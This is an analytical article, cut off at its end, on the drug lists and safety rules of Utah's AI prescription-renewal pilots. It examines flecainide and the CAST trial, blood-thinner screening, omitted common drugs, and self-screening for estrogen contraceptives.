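Doctronic has maintained that it left higher-risk prescriptions out of the pilot, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, but some Medical Board members objected in March to particular drugs on the list. The two sides may have meant different things by risk. Doctronic's formulary page gives controlled substances, injectables and short-course antibiotics as examples of "higher-risk categories". A dangerous tablet that people take for years falls into none of these, and in March the same page listed flecainide for "heart rhythm problems".

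### Flecainide and the CAST trial

Doctors prescribe flecainide mostly for atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of beating. The drug slows the electrical signal that triggers each heartbeat, which can keep an otherwise healthy heart in a steady rhythm. But in a heart scarred by a heart attack, the slowed signal can circle the scar and set off a rhythm so fast that the heart pumps almost no blood.

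The evidence for this comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored in the late 1980s. People with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. CAST tested whether the drugs saved lives.

The researchers enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and whose extra beats caused few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried one or more of flecainide, encainide (which works much like flecainide) and moricizine. Patients entered the main trial only if a drug suppressed their extra beats. The researchers then randomly assigned them to keep taking that drug or to take a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which.

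In April 1989 the researchers stopped the flecainide and encainide part of the trial early because too many patients were dying. Echt and colleagues published the final results in 1991:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate over about 10 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flecainide or encainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Flecainide's boxed warning counts both deaths and cardiac arrests that patients survived. These occurred in 16 of 315 patients on flecainide (5.1%) and 7 of 309 on the matching placebo (2.3%). That difference could just about be due to chance, but encainide showed the same pattern.

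Cardiologists responded to CAST by avoiding flecainide in people with a previous heart attack or a weakened heart. Many patients with atrial fibrillation and no other heart disease take it safely for years, and CAST doesn't show that the drug is as dangerous for them as it was for the patients in the trial. The danger in a renewal is that the patient may have had a heart attack or developed a weakened heart since starting the drug. About one heart attack in five is silent, meaning the patient doesn't recognize it.

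The AI asks whether the drug is working and whether the patient has side effects, but these questions are poorly suited to catching new heart disease. In CAST's main trial, the drug was working for every patient, in that it had suppressed their extra beats, but it still killed some of them. A doctor would check for new heart disease with an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and perhaps an ultrasound scan.

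Flecainide can also become dangerous when a patient stops taking another drug prescribed with it. In some people, flecainide turns atrial fibrillation into a slower, more regular rhythm that passes straight through to the lower chambers of the heart, which then beat far too fast. Doctors often add diltiazem, verapamil or a beta blocker such as metoprolol to prevent this. A patient who renewed the flecainide but let the metoprolol lapse would lose that protection. The dispensing record should show the lapse, but the software would have to check for it.

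### Why flecainide was on the list, and why it came off

Neither Doctronic nor the state has explained why the pilot includes flecainide. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) lists it for "arrhythmia", the general word for an abnormal heart rhythm, and gives no reason for including any particular drug. Doctronic aimed for the most commonly prescribed medications in Utah, but that only weakly explains flecainide's inclusion, because American doctors prescribe warfarin much more often and it isn't on the list.

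More likely, flecainide met every criterion the drafters applied. It's a tablet that people take for years, it has no appeal as a recreational drug, and its main safety check is an ECG, so a rule about blood tests wouldn't exclude it. It also fits the wording of Doctronic's promise of drugs with "established safety profiles", because its risks are well known, including CAST's finding that it can kill.

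In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide and, "on the same reasoning", other antiarrhythmic drugs. It gave very little reasoning. It listed "antiarrhythmic exposure" among the concerns that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised and said it had consulted clinical experts, but didn't mention CAST or the boxed warning.

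The proposal to remove antiarrhythmic drugs as a class is hard to interpret. Flecainide is the only drug that Schedule C lists for "arrhythmia". The schedule also lists two blood thinners for atrial fibrillation, but they prevent clots and don't correct the rhythm, so removing the class may have affected no other drug. However, the standard classification of antiarrhythmic drugs also includes beta blockers, diltiazem and verapamil, so a literal reading would remove nine more drugs from the cardiovascular class, including metoprolol, one of the most widely used heart drugs in the country. The office almost certainly meant drugs like amiodarone, sotalol and propafenone. None of these was on the list, so the practical effect would be to stop Doctronic from adding them later.

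Removing flecainide does patients fairly little harm. Few people take it, and someone who runs out will usually have palpitations and breathlessness again, which are unpleasant but seldom fatal if the person is still taking a blood thinner.

### How many drugs the state has removed

Public accounts differ on how many drugs have been removed from the list since launch. The AI Office's FAQ lists two, flecainide and the butalbital headache pill, while the State of Utah's slides for the Medical Board include the removal of one unnamed drug among the improvements to the pilot. On July 6, Perrone reported for the Associated Press that "several medications" had been removed, including one for irregular heartbeats.

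The slides have no date. They were probably for the Utah Medical Board's June 18 meeting, because the minutes record Zachary Boyd presenting the same topics: updates to the pilots, ideas for long-term regulation, and risks and benefits.

The single drug on the slides was most likely flecainide, the only listed drug that the May memorandum proposed by name to remove. The other improvements on the slides closely match the memorandum's proposed changes to health records, Doctronic's legal terms and the handling of certain drugs. The butalbital pill raised a separate problem because it was a controlled substance under Utah law, and it may have been removed at another time.

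The word "several" is harder to explain. It may loosely mean two, or it may also cover the drugs that outside reviewers had Doctronic remove before launch, which the office also describes as "several" medications. A third drug could have been removed after launch, but nobody has named one.

### The blood thinners and Alan Smith's objection

The state kept all five blood thinners on the list and proposed special rules for three of them:

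| Drug | How it works | Listed use | In the proposed rules? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apixaban | Blocks factor Xa, a protein that helps blood clot | Atrial fibrillation; clots in the legs or lungs | Yes |
| Rivaroxaban | Blocks factor Xa | Atrial fibrillation; clots in the legs or lungs | Yes |
| Clopidogrel | Stops platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, from clumping | Heart disease | Yes |
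| Ticagrelor | Stops platelets from clumping | Heart disease | No |
| Aspirin | Stops platelets from clumping, more weakly | Heart disease; pain and fever | No |

The first two are anticoagulants, and the other three are antiplatelet drugs. All five prevent harmful clots by making it harder for blood to clot, so bleeding is the main risk.

Alan Smith, the Medical Board's chair, used blood thinners as his example when he criticized the pilot to Perrone. He pointed out that a blood thinner can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer or another condition that causes internal bleeding. Even if the prescription was right six months ago and the patient is taking it as directed, an ulcer that would otherwise have caused some pain can bleed heavily.

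At the Board's March meeting, Smith was afraid that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", KUER reported. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months of the pilot, but that is weak evidence about the safety of renewing blood thinners this way. In ARISTOTLE, a trial that compared apixaban with warfarin in 18,201 people with atrial fibrillation, about 2.1% of those on apixaban had major bleeding each year. At that rate, 100 patients taking apixaban for three months would most likely have no major bleeding, whether or not anyone had checked their renewals properly.

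### The proposed rules for blood thinners

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's proposal, the AI would ask about four things each time a patient requests apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel:

- **Bleeding:** unusual bruises, black stools, blood in the urine, coughing up blood, or small cuts that keep bleeding.
- **Signs of bleeding inside the skull**, which can include a sudden severe headache, confusion or weakness on one side.
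- **Other drugs:** whether the patient has recently started aspirin or an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen.
- **Procedures:** any recent or planned surgery or other invasive procedure.

A single yes would send the request to a physician.

These questions address part of Smith's objection. Black stools are a classic sign of a bleeding ulcer, and many patients wouldn't mention them unless asked. But an ulcer can bleed too slowly for the patient to see anything, and the first sign may be tiredness or a low blood count. In May, Smith argued more broadly to the Utah Medical Board that the AI can only be as good as the information it gets, and that patients leave things out of their medical history, sometimes unintentionally.

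The question about other drugs is too narrow because it covers only painkillers the patient has recently started. Someone who has taken naproxen every day for years could truthfully answer no. Naproxen and eight other anti-inflammatory drugs are on the formulary, so the AI might even have renewed the painkiller. Sertraline and similar antidepressants also raise the risk of bleeding somewhat. Clopidogrel interacts with two heartburn drugs on the formulary, omeprazole and esomeprazole. The liver has to convert clopidogrel into its active form, and both drugs interfere with that step, so clopidogrel's label advises against combining them. The AI's general check for interactions ought to catch these combinations, but the office evidently didn't think that check was enough for ibuprofen.

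Escalation is also too slow for some answers. A patient who reports signs of bleeding in the skull needs an ambulance. Doctronic promised to get urgent cases to a physician immediately, but the office's proposal doesn't include telling the patient to call 911.

The office would also limit the first renewal to 30 days. Around day 90, the patient would have to see a physician, who would check their kidneys and decide whether they still need the drug. A physician would then review the case twice a year. Doctronic would need current laboratory results on file before releasing the drug.

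Both parts of the day-90 visit have a clear medical purpose. The kidneys clear some of the apixaban and rivaroxaban from the body, so blood levels can rise when kidney function declines. For atrial fibrillation, the usual apixaban dose is 5 mg twice a day, but the labeled dose is half that for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: they are at least 80 years old, weigh 60 kg or less, or have a creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL. A 79-year-old man who weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 1.6 should take 5 mg, but his recommended dose drops to 2.5 mg when he turns 80, even if his health hasn't changed. The AI could work this out if it had the creatinine result, but it can't change the dose and would have to escalate. The kidney check is less useful for clopidogrel, whose dose doesn't depend on kidney function.

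Many people need a blood thinner only for a limited time. After a first clot in the leg, doctors often stop treatment after three to six months if the cause was temporary, such as surgery. After placing a stent, a small tube that holds a heart artery open, they commonly prescribe clopidogrel with aspirin for six to 12 months and then stop one of the two. A patient who keeps taking the drug past that point may risk bleeding for little benefit. The dispensing record shows how long someone has taken clopidogrel but not when their cardiologist planned to stop it.

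Treatment for a new clot also starts with a higher dose. Patients take 15 mg of rivaroxaban twice a day for three weeks, then 20 mg once a day. A patient who photographed the label from the first three weeks could ask for a daily dose 50% higher than they now need. The Surescripts check should find the later prescription if a pharmacy has already filled it.

The requirement for laboratory results is stricter than the office's general policy, which lets patients decline to share their health records. Someone who declines could still use Doctronic for most drugs but apparently couldn't renew apixaban unless the company got the results some other way. The office doesn't define "current", so it's unclear whether a creatinine result from ten months ago would count.

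### Why the rules omit ticagrelor

The office wrote its blood thinner rules for "the anticoagulants and antiplatelet agents apixaban, rivaroxaban, and clopidogrel". For flecainide it extended the proposal to the wider class, and for steroids it gave two drugs as examples. The blood thinner rules have no such wording, so they don't cover ticagrelor.

Leaving out aspirin makes some sense, because anyone can buy it and the usual dose for heart disease is low. There's no similar case for leaving out ticagrelor, which prevents clots more strongly than clopidogrel and is often given to people who have just had a heart attack. In PLATO, a trial that compared the two drugs in 18,624 patients with an actual or threatened heart attack, major bleeding unrelated to bypass surgery affected 4.5% of patients on ticagrelor and 3.8% of those on clopidogrel. Ticagrelor's label has a boxed warning about bleeding,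 while clopidogrel's boxed warning is about people whose genes prevent the drug from working.

Ticagrelor also interacts with aspirin, which the screening questions would have helped address. Its label recommends 75 to 100 mg of aspirin a day, because higher doses seem to make ticagrelor less effective. A standard aspirin tablet for pain contains 325 mg. Schedule C lists aspirin for both heart disease and pain, with no dose.

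This was most likely an oversight, perhaps because no board member had mentioned ticagrelor. Under the proposal as written, a patient on clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding at every renewal and see a physician by day 90, while a patient on ticagrelor, the stronger drug, would get only the AI's standard questions.

### The danger of running out

The argument against removing blood thinners altogether is that going without them can be as dangerous as bleeding. Apixaban and rivaroxaban both have boxed warnings that stopping early raises the risk of clots, including strokes. Their effect largely wears off within a day or two. In the trials behind those warnings, strokes increased when patients with atrial fibrillation switched from the study drug to warfarin, which takes several days to work. Switching isn't quite the same as running out, but a patient who runs out has no other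 blood thinner starting to work.

A 1994 analysis pooled five trials in atrial fibrillation and found that 4.5% of untreated patients had a stroke each year, compared with 1.4% of those on warfarin. Apixaban works at least as well as warfarin, so a month without it would cause roughly one extra stroke for every 390 patients. At the rate in the ARISTOTLE trial, about one patient in 560 has major bleeding during a month on apixaban. Strokes also tend to leave worse disabilities than bleeding does, unless the bleeding is in the brain. For a typical patient, then, an unchecked renewal is safer than a missed one. For someone with a new ulcer, the unchecked renewal can easily be more dangerous, and the screening questions are meant to find those people.

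Missing doses of clopidogrel or ticagrelor is most dangerous in the months after a patient gets a stent, because a clot can form inside it and block the artery. Iakovou and colleagues (2005) followed 2,229 patients for nine months after they received drug-coated stents. Clots blocked the stents of 29 patients, 13 of whom died. Stopping the antiplatelet drugs too early was the strongest predictor of a clot. Newer stents clot less often, but cardiologists still warn patients not to stop the drugs without asking them first.

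This means the office's condition on laboratory results carries its own risk. If a patient has four tablets left and no recent creatinine result, refusing the renewal could do more harm than granting it. The office doesn't explain what Doctronic should do in that case. Renewing for just long enough to get the patient tested would be safer than refusing or renewing for 90 days. Utah's emergency refill rule might let the patient get tablets in the meantime, but only if the patient knows to ask the pharmacist.

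The State of Utah's slides describe the system's general overcaution as good. With a blood thinner, that's true only if the physician answers before the patient runs out of pills.

### What emergency hospital data suggest about the list

Hospital records offer a way to check whether the state singled out the right drugs. Budnitz, Lovegrove and colleagues (2011), in *Emergency Hospitalizations for Adverse Drug Events in Older Americans*, used records from 58 hospitals to estimate national figures for people aged 65 and over. Harm from medicines put about 100,000 of them in the hospital each year from 2007 to 2009. Four groups of drugs accounted for two-thirds of these admissions:

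| Drug group | Share of admissions | On the signed formulary? | Special rule proposed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warfarin | 33% | No | Not needed |
| Insulin | 14% | No | Not needed |
| Antiplatelet drugs | 13% | Clopidogrel, ticagrelor, aspirin | Clopidogrel only |
| Diabetes tablets | 11% | Eight drugs | None |

The formulary does fairly well on this test because it leaves out the two worst groups, which together account for nearly half of the admissions. But the figures date from before apixaban and rivaroxaban were available for atrial fibrillation in the United States. Many patients who would once have taken warfarin now take one of these drugs, which can still cause bleeding. A later study by Budnitz and colleagues, covering 2017 to 2019, found that anticoagulants sent more older people to emergency departments than any other kind of drug taken as treatment, followed by diabetes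 drugs.

These totals also depend on how many people take each drug, so they don't measure the danger to any one patient. Flecainide would add very little to the totals because few people take it. But the totals are a sensible guide to where harm will occur in a program that may eventually renew prescriptions for thousands of people.

### Glipizide and glimepiride

Sulfonylureas, which include glipizide and glimepiride, are the main concern among the diabetes tablets because they can push blood sugar too low. Metformin, sitagliptin and the other diabetes tablets on the list rarely do this when taken alone. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices includes sulfonylureas, anticoagulants and insulin on its list of high-alert drugs that people take at home. The AI Office's May memorandum proposes no rule for glipizide or glimepiride.

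A patient who has been stable on glipizide for years can develop low blood sugar without any change in dose. The risk rises if they lose weight, skip meals, drink more alcohol, have failing kidneys or take an antibiotic that strengthens the drug's effect. In an older person, low blood sugar can lead to a fall, and the family may mistake the confusion it causes for dementia. Because the tablets keep working for many hours, blood sugar can drop again after the patient has eaten something sweet and recovered. Beta blockers, which many people with diabetes take for blood pressure, can hide the trembling and racing heart that would otherwise warn them.

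The risk is modest for most people. GRADE, a trial of 5,047 people with type 2 diabetes who were already taking metformin, compared four additional drugs over an average of five years. Severe low blood sugar affected 2.2% of those assigned to glimepiride and 0.7% of those assigned to sitagliptin. The glimepiride rate is less than 0.5% a year, well below the rate of major bleeding on apixaban. A lighter rule than the one for blood thinners would therefore be reasonable. But the average participant was in their fifties, and the risk rises with age. The American Geriatrics Society recommends avoiding sulfonylureas as an early choice for older adults. If a patient needs one, it prefers glipizide to glimepiride because glipizide doesn't last as long. The formulary does leave out glyburide, a long-acting sulfonylurea with a worse safety record than either.

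The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy listed hemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, among the test results that a health record might contain. It mentioned A1c only as a guide to when diabetes treatment needs strengthening. For an 80-year-old on glimepiride, a low A1c can be more urgent than a high one, because it may mean the treatment is already too strong.

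A simple rule for these two drugs could require the AI to ask about low blood sugar readings, missed meals, weight loss and new medicines before each renewal, and to send any patient with a worrying answer to a physician. A patient who waits a few days for the physician's answer will usually have higher blood sugar for a while, which is much less dangerous than going a few days without apixaban's protection from stroke.

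## Common drugs left off without a stated reason

Trazodone, an antidepressant that many people take to help them sleep, isn't on the list of drugs that patients can renew through Doctronic, and no published rule explains why. Oxycodone and insulin are also excluded, but a published rule covers each of them. Trazodone isn't a controlled substance, an injectable or an antibiotic, and it doesn't normally require regular blood tests.

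An unexplained omission doesn't show whether the drafters considered the drug dangerous, but early news coverage encouraged people to assume they did. TownLift's *Utah’s new health pilot puts AI in charge of some prescription refills* (2026), citing Politico, reported that the pilot excludes categories "such as" pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables for safety reasons. The phrase "such as" suggests that safety also explains other omissions.

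According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ, "higher-risk categories needing continuous monitoring" have stayed outside the state's clinical pilots. The FAQ doesn't name the categories, so the statement could cover many of the omitted drugs. Antipsychotics could be one category, but it's hard to see how trazodone would fit.

### Comparison with national prescribing

National figures are only a rough substitute for Utah's, but they show which drugs are surprisingly missing from a list of common prescriptions. ClinCalc, a drug information website, ranks the 300 most prescribed drugs in the United States using a federal household survey.

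Schedule C includes all of the ten most prescribed drugs in recent years except gabapentin, which is a controlled substance in Utah. The unexplained omissions are further down that ranking. The ranks below are approximate because they change from year to year. Neither Doctronic nor the state has said why any of these drugs were left out, so the safety concerns are inferences from the warnings on US drug labels.

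| Missing drug | Approximate US rank | Possible safety concern (inferred) | Listed drugs with a similar concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trazodone | Top 25 | Abnormal heart rhythm; erections that last for hours | Citalopram (rhythm), sildenafil (erections) |
| Potassium chloride | Top 50 | High potassium, which can stop the heart | Spironolactone |
| Quetiapine, aripiprazole and other antipsychotics | Top 100 for the most common | Diabetes; involuntary movements; more deaths among older people with dementia | Metoclopramide (movements) |
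| Clonidine | Top 100 | A sharp rise in blood pressure if the patient stops suddenly | Propranolol and other beta blockers (heart problems after stopping) |
| Amitriptyline | Around 100th | Fatal overdose; abnormal heart rhythm | Nortriptyline, doxepin |
| Sumatriptan | Around 100th | Narrowed arteries, which are dangerous in heart disease | Rizatriptan |
| Mirtazapine | Around 100th | Drowsiness; weight gain; rarely, a loss of white blood cells | Hydroxyzine (drowsiness) |
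| Carbidopa with levodopa | Around 200th | Hallucinations; fever and rigid muscles if the patient stops suddenly | Pramipexole, ropinirole |

Popularity doesn't explain most of these omissions, since the pilot includes nortriptyline, rizatriptan and flecainide, which doctors prescribe far less often than trazodone. Schedule C writes combination drugs the way ClinCalc does, with the ingredients in alphabetical order and separated by a semicolon, as in "Hydrochlorothiazide; Lisinopril", so the drafters may have started from ClinCalc's ranking or a similar one. If they did, someone probably saw trazodone and removed it.

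The safety concerns don't explain much either, because nearly all of them also apply to drugs on the list. Trazodone has a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts in young people, but so do sertraline and every other antidepressant in Schedule C. Trazodone's use for insomnia doesn't seem to explain its omission either. The FDA has approved it only for depression, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract includes other unapproved uses, such as metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome and propranolol for anxiety.

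Potassium chloride and the antipsychotics are the easiest omissions to justify. Patients who take potassium need blood tests to check that the dose is right, and guidelines recommend regular blood sugar and cholesterol tests for people on antipsychotics. Both could fall under the office's stated exclusion of drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, although that exclusion evidently didn't keep out spironolactone or metformin. Antipsychotics also treat schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and patients with these conditions may not realize they are relapsing and may give the AI misleading answers.

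The likely safety concern with clonidine is that stopping it suddenly is dangerous, but that is also a reason to include it, because a patient whose prescription has expired needs a renewal quickly. The drafters may have left it out because doctors also prescribe it for ADHD.

Some absences probably have nothing to do with safety. The list includes omeprazole, esomeprazole and pantoprazole but not lansoprazole, a closely related heartburn drug sold without a prescription. Few doctors would consider lansoprazole more dangerous than the other three.

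### Similar drugs treated differently

The clearest inconsistency is that the list includes rizatriptan but not sumatriptan. Both are triptans, which stop a migraine partly by narrowing blood vessels around the brain. They can also narrow the heart's arteries, so both labels rule them out for people with coronary artery disease, a past stroke or uncontrolled high blood pressure. Taking either drug too often can cause more headaches.

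Rizatriptan is harder to renew safely than sumatriptan in one respect, because it interacts with propranolol and sumatriptan doesn't. Propranolol raises the amount of rizatriptan in the blood, so an adult who takes both should use the 5 mg rizatriptan tablet, not the 10 mg one. Schedule C lists propranolol for migraine, so the AI could receive requests for both drugs from the same person.

The most plausible explanation for leaving off sumatriptan is that it also comes as an injection, while rizatriptan comes only as tablets. The drafters may have removed it along with the other injectables, without noticing that most patients take it by mouth. If so, they could have listed "sumatriptan tablets", as they did with "lidocaine patch".

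Nortriptyline and amitriptyline are even more alike, because the body turns part of each dose of amitriptyline into nortriptyline. Both are tricyclics, an older family of antidepressants that doctors now often prescribe in small doses for nerve pain or to prevent migraines. An overdose of either can stop the heart. Nortriptyline tends to cause less drowsiness and less dizziness on standing, which might justify listing it without amitriptyline, except that the list also includes doxepin, another tricyclic, which is about as sedating as amitriptyline at full doses. Doxepin is a fairly mild sleeping pill at very small doses, but Schedule C sets no maximum dose and lists it for depression and anxiety as well as insomnia.

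The chest pain drugs also fit poorly with the idea of a maintenance list. Schedule C includes nitroglycerin, which many patients keep for an attack and may seldom use, but not isosorbide mononitrate, a related tablet that people take every day to prevent attacks. For Parkinson's, it lists only pramipexole and ropinirole, and leaves out carbidopa with levodopa, the standard treatment. Those two may be listed because doctors also prescribe them for restless legs, their second diagnosis in Schedule C. Leaving levodopa out is reasonable because many patients need frequent dose changes as the disease progresses, and the AI can't make them. However, pramipexole and ropinirole often need adjusting as the disease progresses too.

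### Legion Health's psychiatric drugs

In mid-March 2026 Utah signed a second renewal agreement, with Legion Health, whose AI renews only psychiatric medications. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) names 13 drugs from Legion's formulary. Eleven of them are also on Doctronic's list: fluoxetine, sertraline, escitalopram, citalopram, paroxetine, venlafaxine, desvenlafaxine, duloxetine, bupropion, buspirone and hydroxyzine. Doctronic's list leaves out the other two, trazodone and mirtazapine.

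The state therefore doesn't consider trazodone or mirtazapine too dangerous for an AI to renew. A simple explanation for the difference between the pilots is that Legion asked for trazodone and Doctronic didn't, or that a reviewer objected to it in only one pilot. Legion's more specific safety checks are a less convincing explanation. A comparison of the two pilots by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists signs that make Legion's system hand a patient to a clinician immediately, including suicidal thoughts, mania and pregnancy, while Doctronic's contract has only general triggers. But if trazodone required those specific checks, Doctronic would also need them for sertraline, which it is allowed to renew.

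Legion's agreement is much clearer about what it leaves out. According to TechRepublic, it excludes:

- controlled substances;
- benzodiazepines and hypnotics (sleeping pills);
- antipsychotics, including clozapine;
- lithium and valproate;
- any medication that needs new laboratory work or ECG monitoring for safe renewal.

A patient who takes quetiapine can read this and know that Legion's AI can't renew it under the current agreement. Doctronic's AI can't renew it either, but its patients have to notice that quetiapine is missing from a list of 192 drugs.

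The last exclusion is also clearer than "routine laboratory monitoring", the ambiguous phrase the state uses for Doctronic. Legion's version excludes a renewal if it would be unsafe without a new test, which a doctor can judge for a particular drug and patient. This wording isn't perfect, since citalopram can disturb the heart's rhythm and some people who take it need an ECG. The agreement would presumably let the AI renew citalopram for most patients and escalate the rest.

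Legion's formulary is also more specific about the drugs. It lists the slow-release forms of venlafaxine and bupropion, while Schedule C gives only their generic names.

### Nolla Health's acne drugs and August AI

Nolla Health's pilot lets AI diagnose acne and start treatment, not just renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is with Magic Health, Inc. and a subsidiary, which use the Nolla name. In October, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported that adults can get first prescriptions and refills for topical drugs, but that the system doesn't treat severe acne.

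The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ lists tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as examples of drugs Nolla's AI may order. The AI may not order any oral drug that acts throughout the body, including hormones and isotretinoin (Accutane), an acne drug that causes severe birth defects. It must block or escalate certain patients, including those who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding.

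None of the three permitted examples is on Doctronic's list. An AI in Utah can therefore start someone on tretinoin cream through Nolla, but Doctronic's AI can't renew it, even for a patient who has used it for ten years. Schedule C leaves out all antibiotics, including clindamycin, but clindamycin gel or lotion is much less likely than the capsules to upset the gut.

The other renewal pilot announced that month is for August AI, a health companion app. ASCO AI in Oncology described the app's task as authorizing routine refills but named no drugs, and noted on October 8 that the pilot hadn't begun. Like every other prescribing pilot so far, this one excludes controlled substances.

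### Whether Utah applies one standard

The case for a single standard is that the office is generally reluctant to test uses of AI in which a mistake could do serious or lasting harm. Nolla's and Doctronic's lists fit this principle better than they first appear to, because starting a drug takes more judgment than continuing one. It therefore makes sense to limit Nolla to mild creams and gels and let Doctronic renew stronger drugs. For example, Nolla's AI can't start certain birth control pills that some doctors prescribe for acne, but Doctronic's AI can renew several of them as contraceptives.

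Doctronic and Legion are a fairer comparison, because both renew existing prescriptions. In its comparison, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy claims "consistent safety standards" for the two but gives only two examples, the ban on controlled substances and phased physician review. Even the phased review differs, because Legion's AI has to agree with clinicians in more than 98% of its first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, while Doctronic's contract sets no pass mark.

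Flecainide is the strongest evidence that the state did not apply a single standard across its pilots. From mid-March, Legion's agreement excluded drugs that need ECG monitoring for safe renewal. Flecainide, whose main safety check is an ECG, was still on Doctronic's list on May 6, when the office proposed removing it. So for at least seven weeks, one pilot's rules would very likely have excluded a drug that the state allowed in another.

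The state's review process makes such differences likely. Each company proposes its own service, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla grants legal relief "solely as outlined in the Proposal". Most applicants go through several rounds of revisions, according to the state's FAQ, but reviewers look for risks in what a company wants to do. The review doesn't require a company to explain why it left a drug out, and reviewers worried about safety have little reason to ask.

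Utah therefore seems to apply the same minimum restrictions to every company, including the ban on controlled substances, and to let each company choose its drugs within those limits, subject to reviewers' objections. This is a reasonable way to run experiments, since a company should test its system on the drugs it knows best. It also means that a drug's absence from Schedule C is poor evidence that the state thinks it's unsafe.

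The more detailed exclusions for Legion and Nolla suggest that the minimum may have risen since Doctronic signed. A written standard will become more useful as the number of pilots grows, because different reviewers could easily reach different decisions about the same drug. In its slides for the Medical Board, the State of Utah asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals.

### What published reasons would let outsiders check

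The state could answer most patients' questions by explaining only why its reviewers removed certain drugs and why others among the 200 most prescribed are missing. For each drug, one line could give the reason and identify who made the decision.

With stated reasons, a pharmacist could check whether the state applies them evenly. If amitriptyline was left out because of the danger of an overdose, doxepin should probably come off the list. If sumatriptan was left out because of the injection, the state could add the tablets. "Doctronic did not propose it" would be a good reason for leaving out lansoprazole, and would keep people from mistaking the omission for a warning. Preventing that mistake matters most for drugs like clonidine, because a patient who thinks the state considers it unsafe might suddenly stop taking it.

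Stated reasons would also show what evidence could change a decision. If Legion's AI renews trazodone for a year without serious problems, that should count in favor of adding it to Doctronic's list, but only if safety was the reason for leaving it out.

Outsiders may struggle to get this information. The FAQ invites people to request unpublished documents under Utah's public records law, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed in its contract with Doctronic to classify the company's application as a protected record. If that application included the first draft of the formulary, the state could refuse to release the draft, and the names of the drugs state reviewers removed might stay secret.

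## Risks that depend on the patient

A formulary can't identify the patients for whom a permitted drug is unsafe, even if it gives a reason for every omission. A contraceptive pill can be safe for a woman for five years and dangerous in the sixth, even at the same dose. If Utah removed every drug that a new illness or a pregnancy could make dangerous, little would remain beyond vitamins and nasal sprays. The pilot therefore depends on the AI's questions to find patients for whom a permitted drug is no longer safe.

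Birth control pills, lisinopril and sertraline are obvious candidates for renewal, but each has a well-known danger that can appear long after the first prescription.

### Birth control after high blood pressure or migraine

Eight contraceptives on the list contain an estrogen, which makes blood clot more easily and can raise blood pressure. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rates contraceptives for people with particular conditions, from 1 (no restriction) to 4 (an unacceptable health risk). Its 2024 criteria give estrogen contraceptives these ratings:

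| Condition | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| Migraine without aura | 2 |
| Blood pressure of 140–159 over 90–99 | 3 |
| Blood pressure of 160 over 100 or higher | 4 |
| Migraine with aura | 4 |

An aura is a temporary disturbance of the senses, most often zigzag lines or a blind spot, that usually comes shortly before the headache. Women who have migraine with aura already have a higher risk of stroke, and estrogen adds to it. A European expert group estimated in 2017 that, of every 100,000 young women with this kind of migraine, about 6 have a stroke each year if they use no hormonal contraception and 37 if they do.

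The added risk is roughly one extra stroke a year for every 3,200 women, so a single bad renewal would very rarely cause one. But a stroke at 30 can disable someone for life, and the norethindrone mini-pill, which is on the same list, prevents pregnancy without estrogen. The AI can't switch a patient to it, so it would have to send her to a physician.

The AI asks about recent health changes, which should reveal high blood pressure if somebody has measured it. It also asks about symptoms, which could reveal an aura, but probably only if the AI describes one. A woman who thinks the zigzag lines come from tiredness could honestly answer that she gets only headaches.

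If she leaves it out, the dispensing record may still show it. A first prescription for rizatriptan suggests migraine, and one for amlodipine suggests high blood pressure. But the record won't show a condition that no doctor has diagnosed. The CDC recommends measuring blood pressure before a woman starts an estrogen contraceptive, and accepts a reading she reports from elsewhere. Doctronic could ask for a recent reading from a pharmacy machine or a home cuff at each renewal, but its contract doesn't require one.

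### How well women screen themselves for the pill

Grossman and colleagues (2008) gave 1,271 women in El Paso, Texas, a checklist of conditions that rule out pills containing estrogen, then compared their answers with a nurse practitioner's assessment, which included a blood pressure reading. The checklist identified 83% of the women who had such a condition. But 6.6% of all the women wrongly concluded that these pills were safe for them, mostly because they didn't know they had high blood pressure. About as many wrongly concluded that the pills were unsafe for them, mainly because they misjudged what kind of headaches they had.

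Shotorbani and colleagues (2006) compared questionnaires from about 400 women in Washington state with their clinicians' assessments. The two agreed more than 90% of the time, and when they differed, the women were more likely than their clinicians to report a problem.

These studies support asking patients directly, and suggest that a blood pressure reading would close the biggest gap. It is harder to judge how far the results apply to Doctronic, because the company hasn't published the wording of its questions. Its patients want a renewal, so they have a reason to play down a headache. But a clinician has already prescribed them the pill, so fewer of them should have a condition that rules it out.

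Utah has accepted self-screening before. A 2018 state law lets pharmacists supply birth control without an individual prescription to women who complete a risk questionnaire. Under that law, though, a pharmacist reviews the answers and can ask about anything that seems odd.

### Lisinopril in early pregnancy

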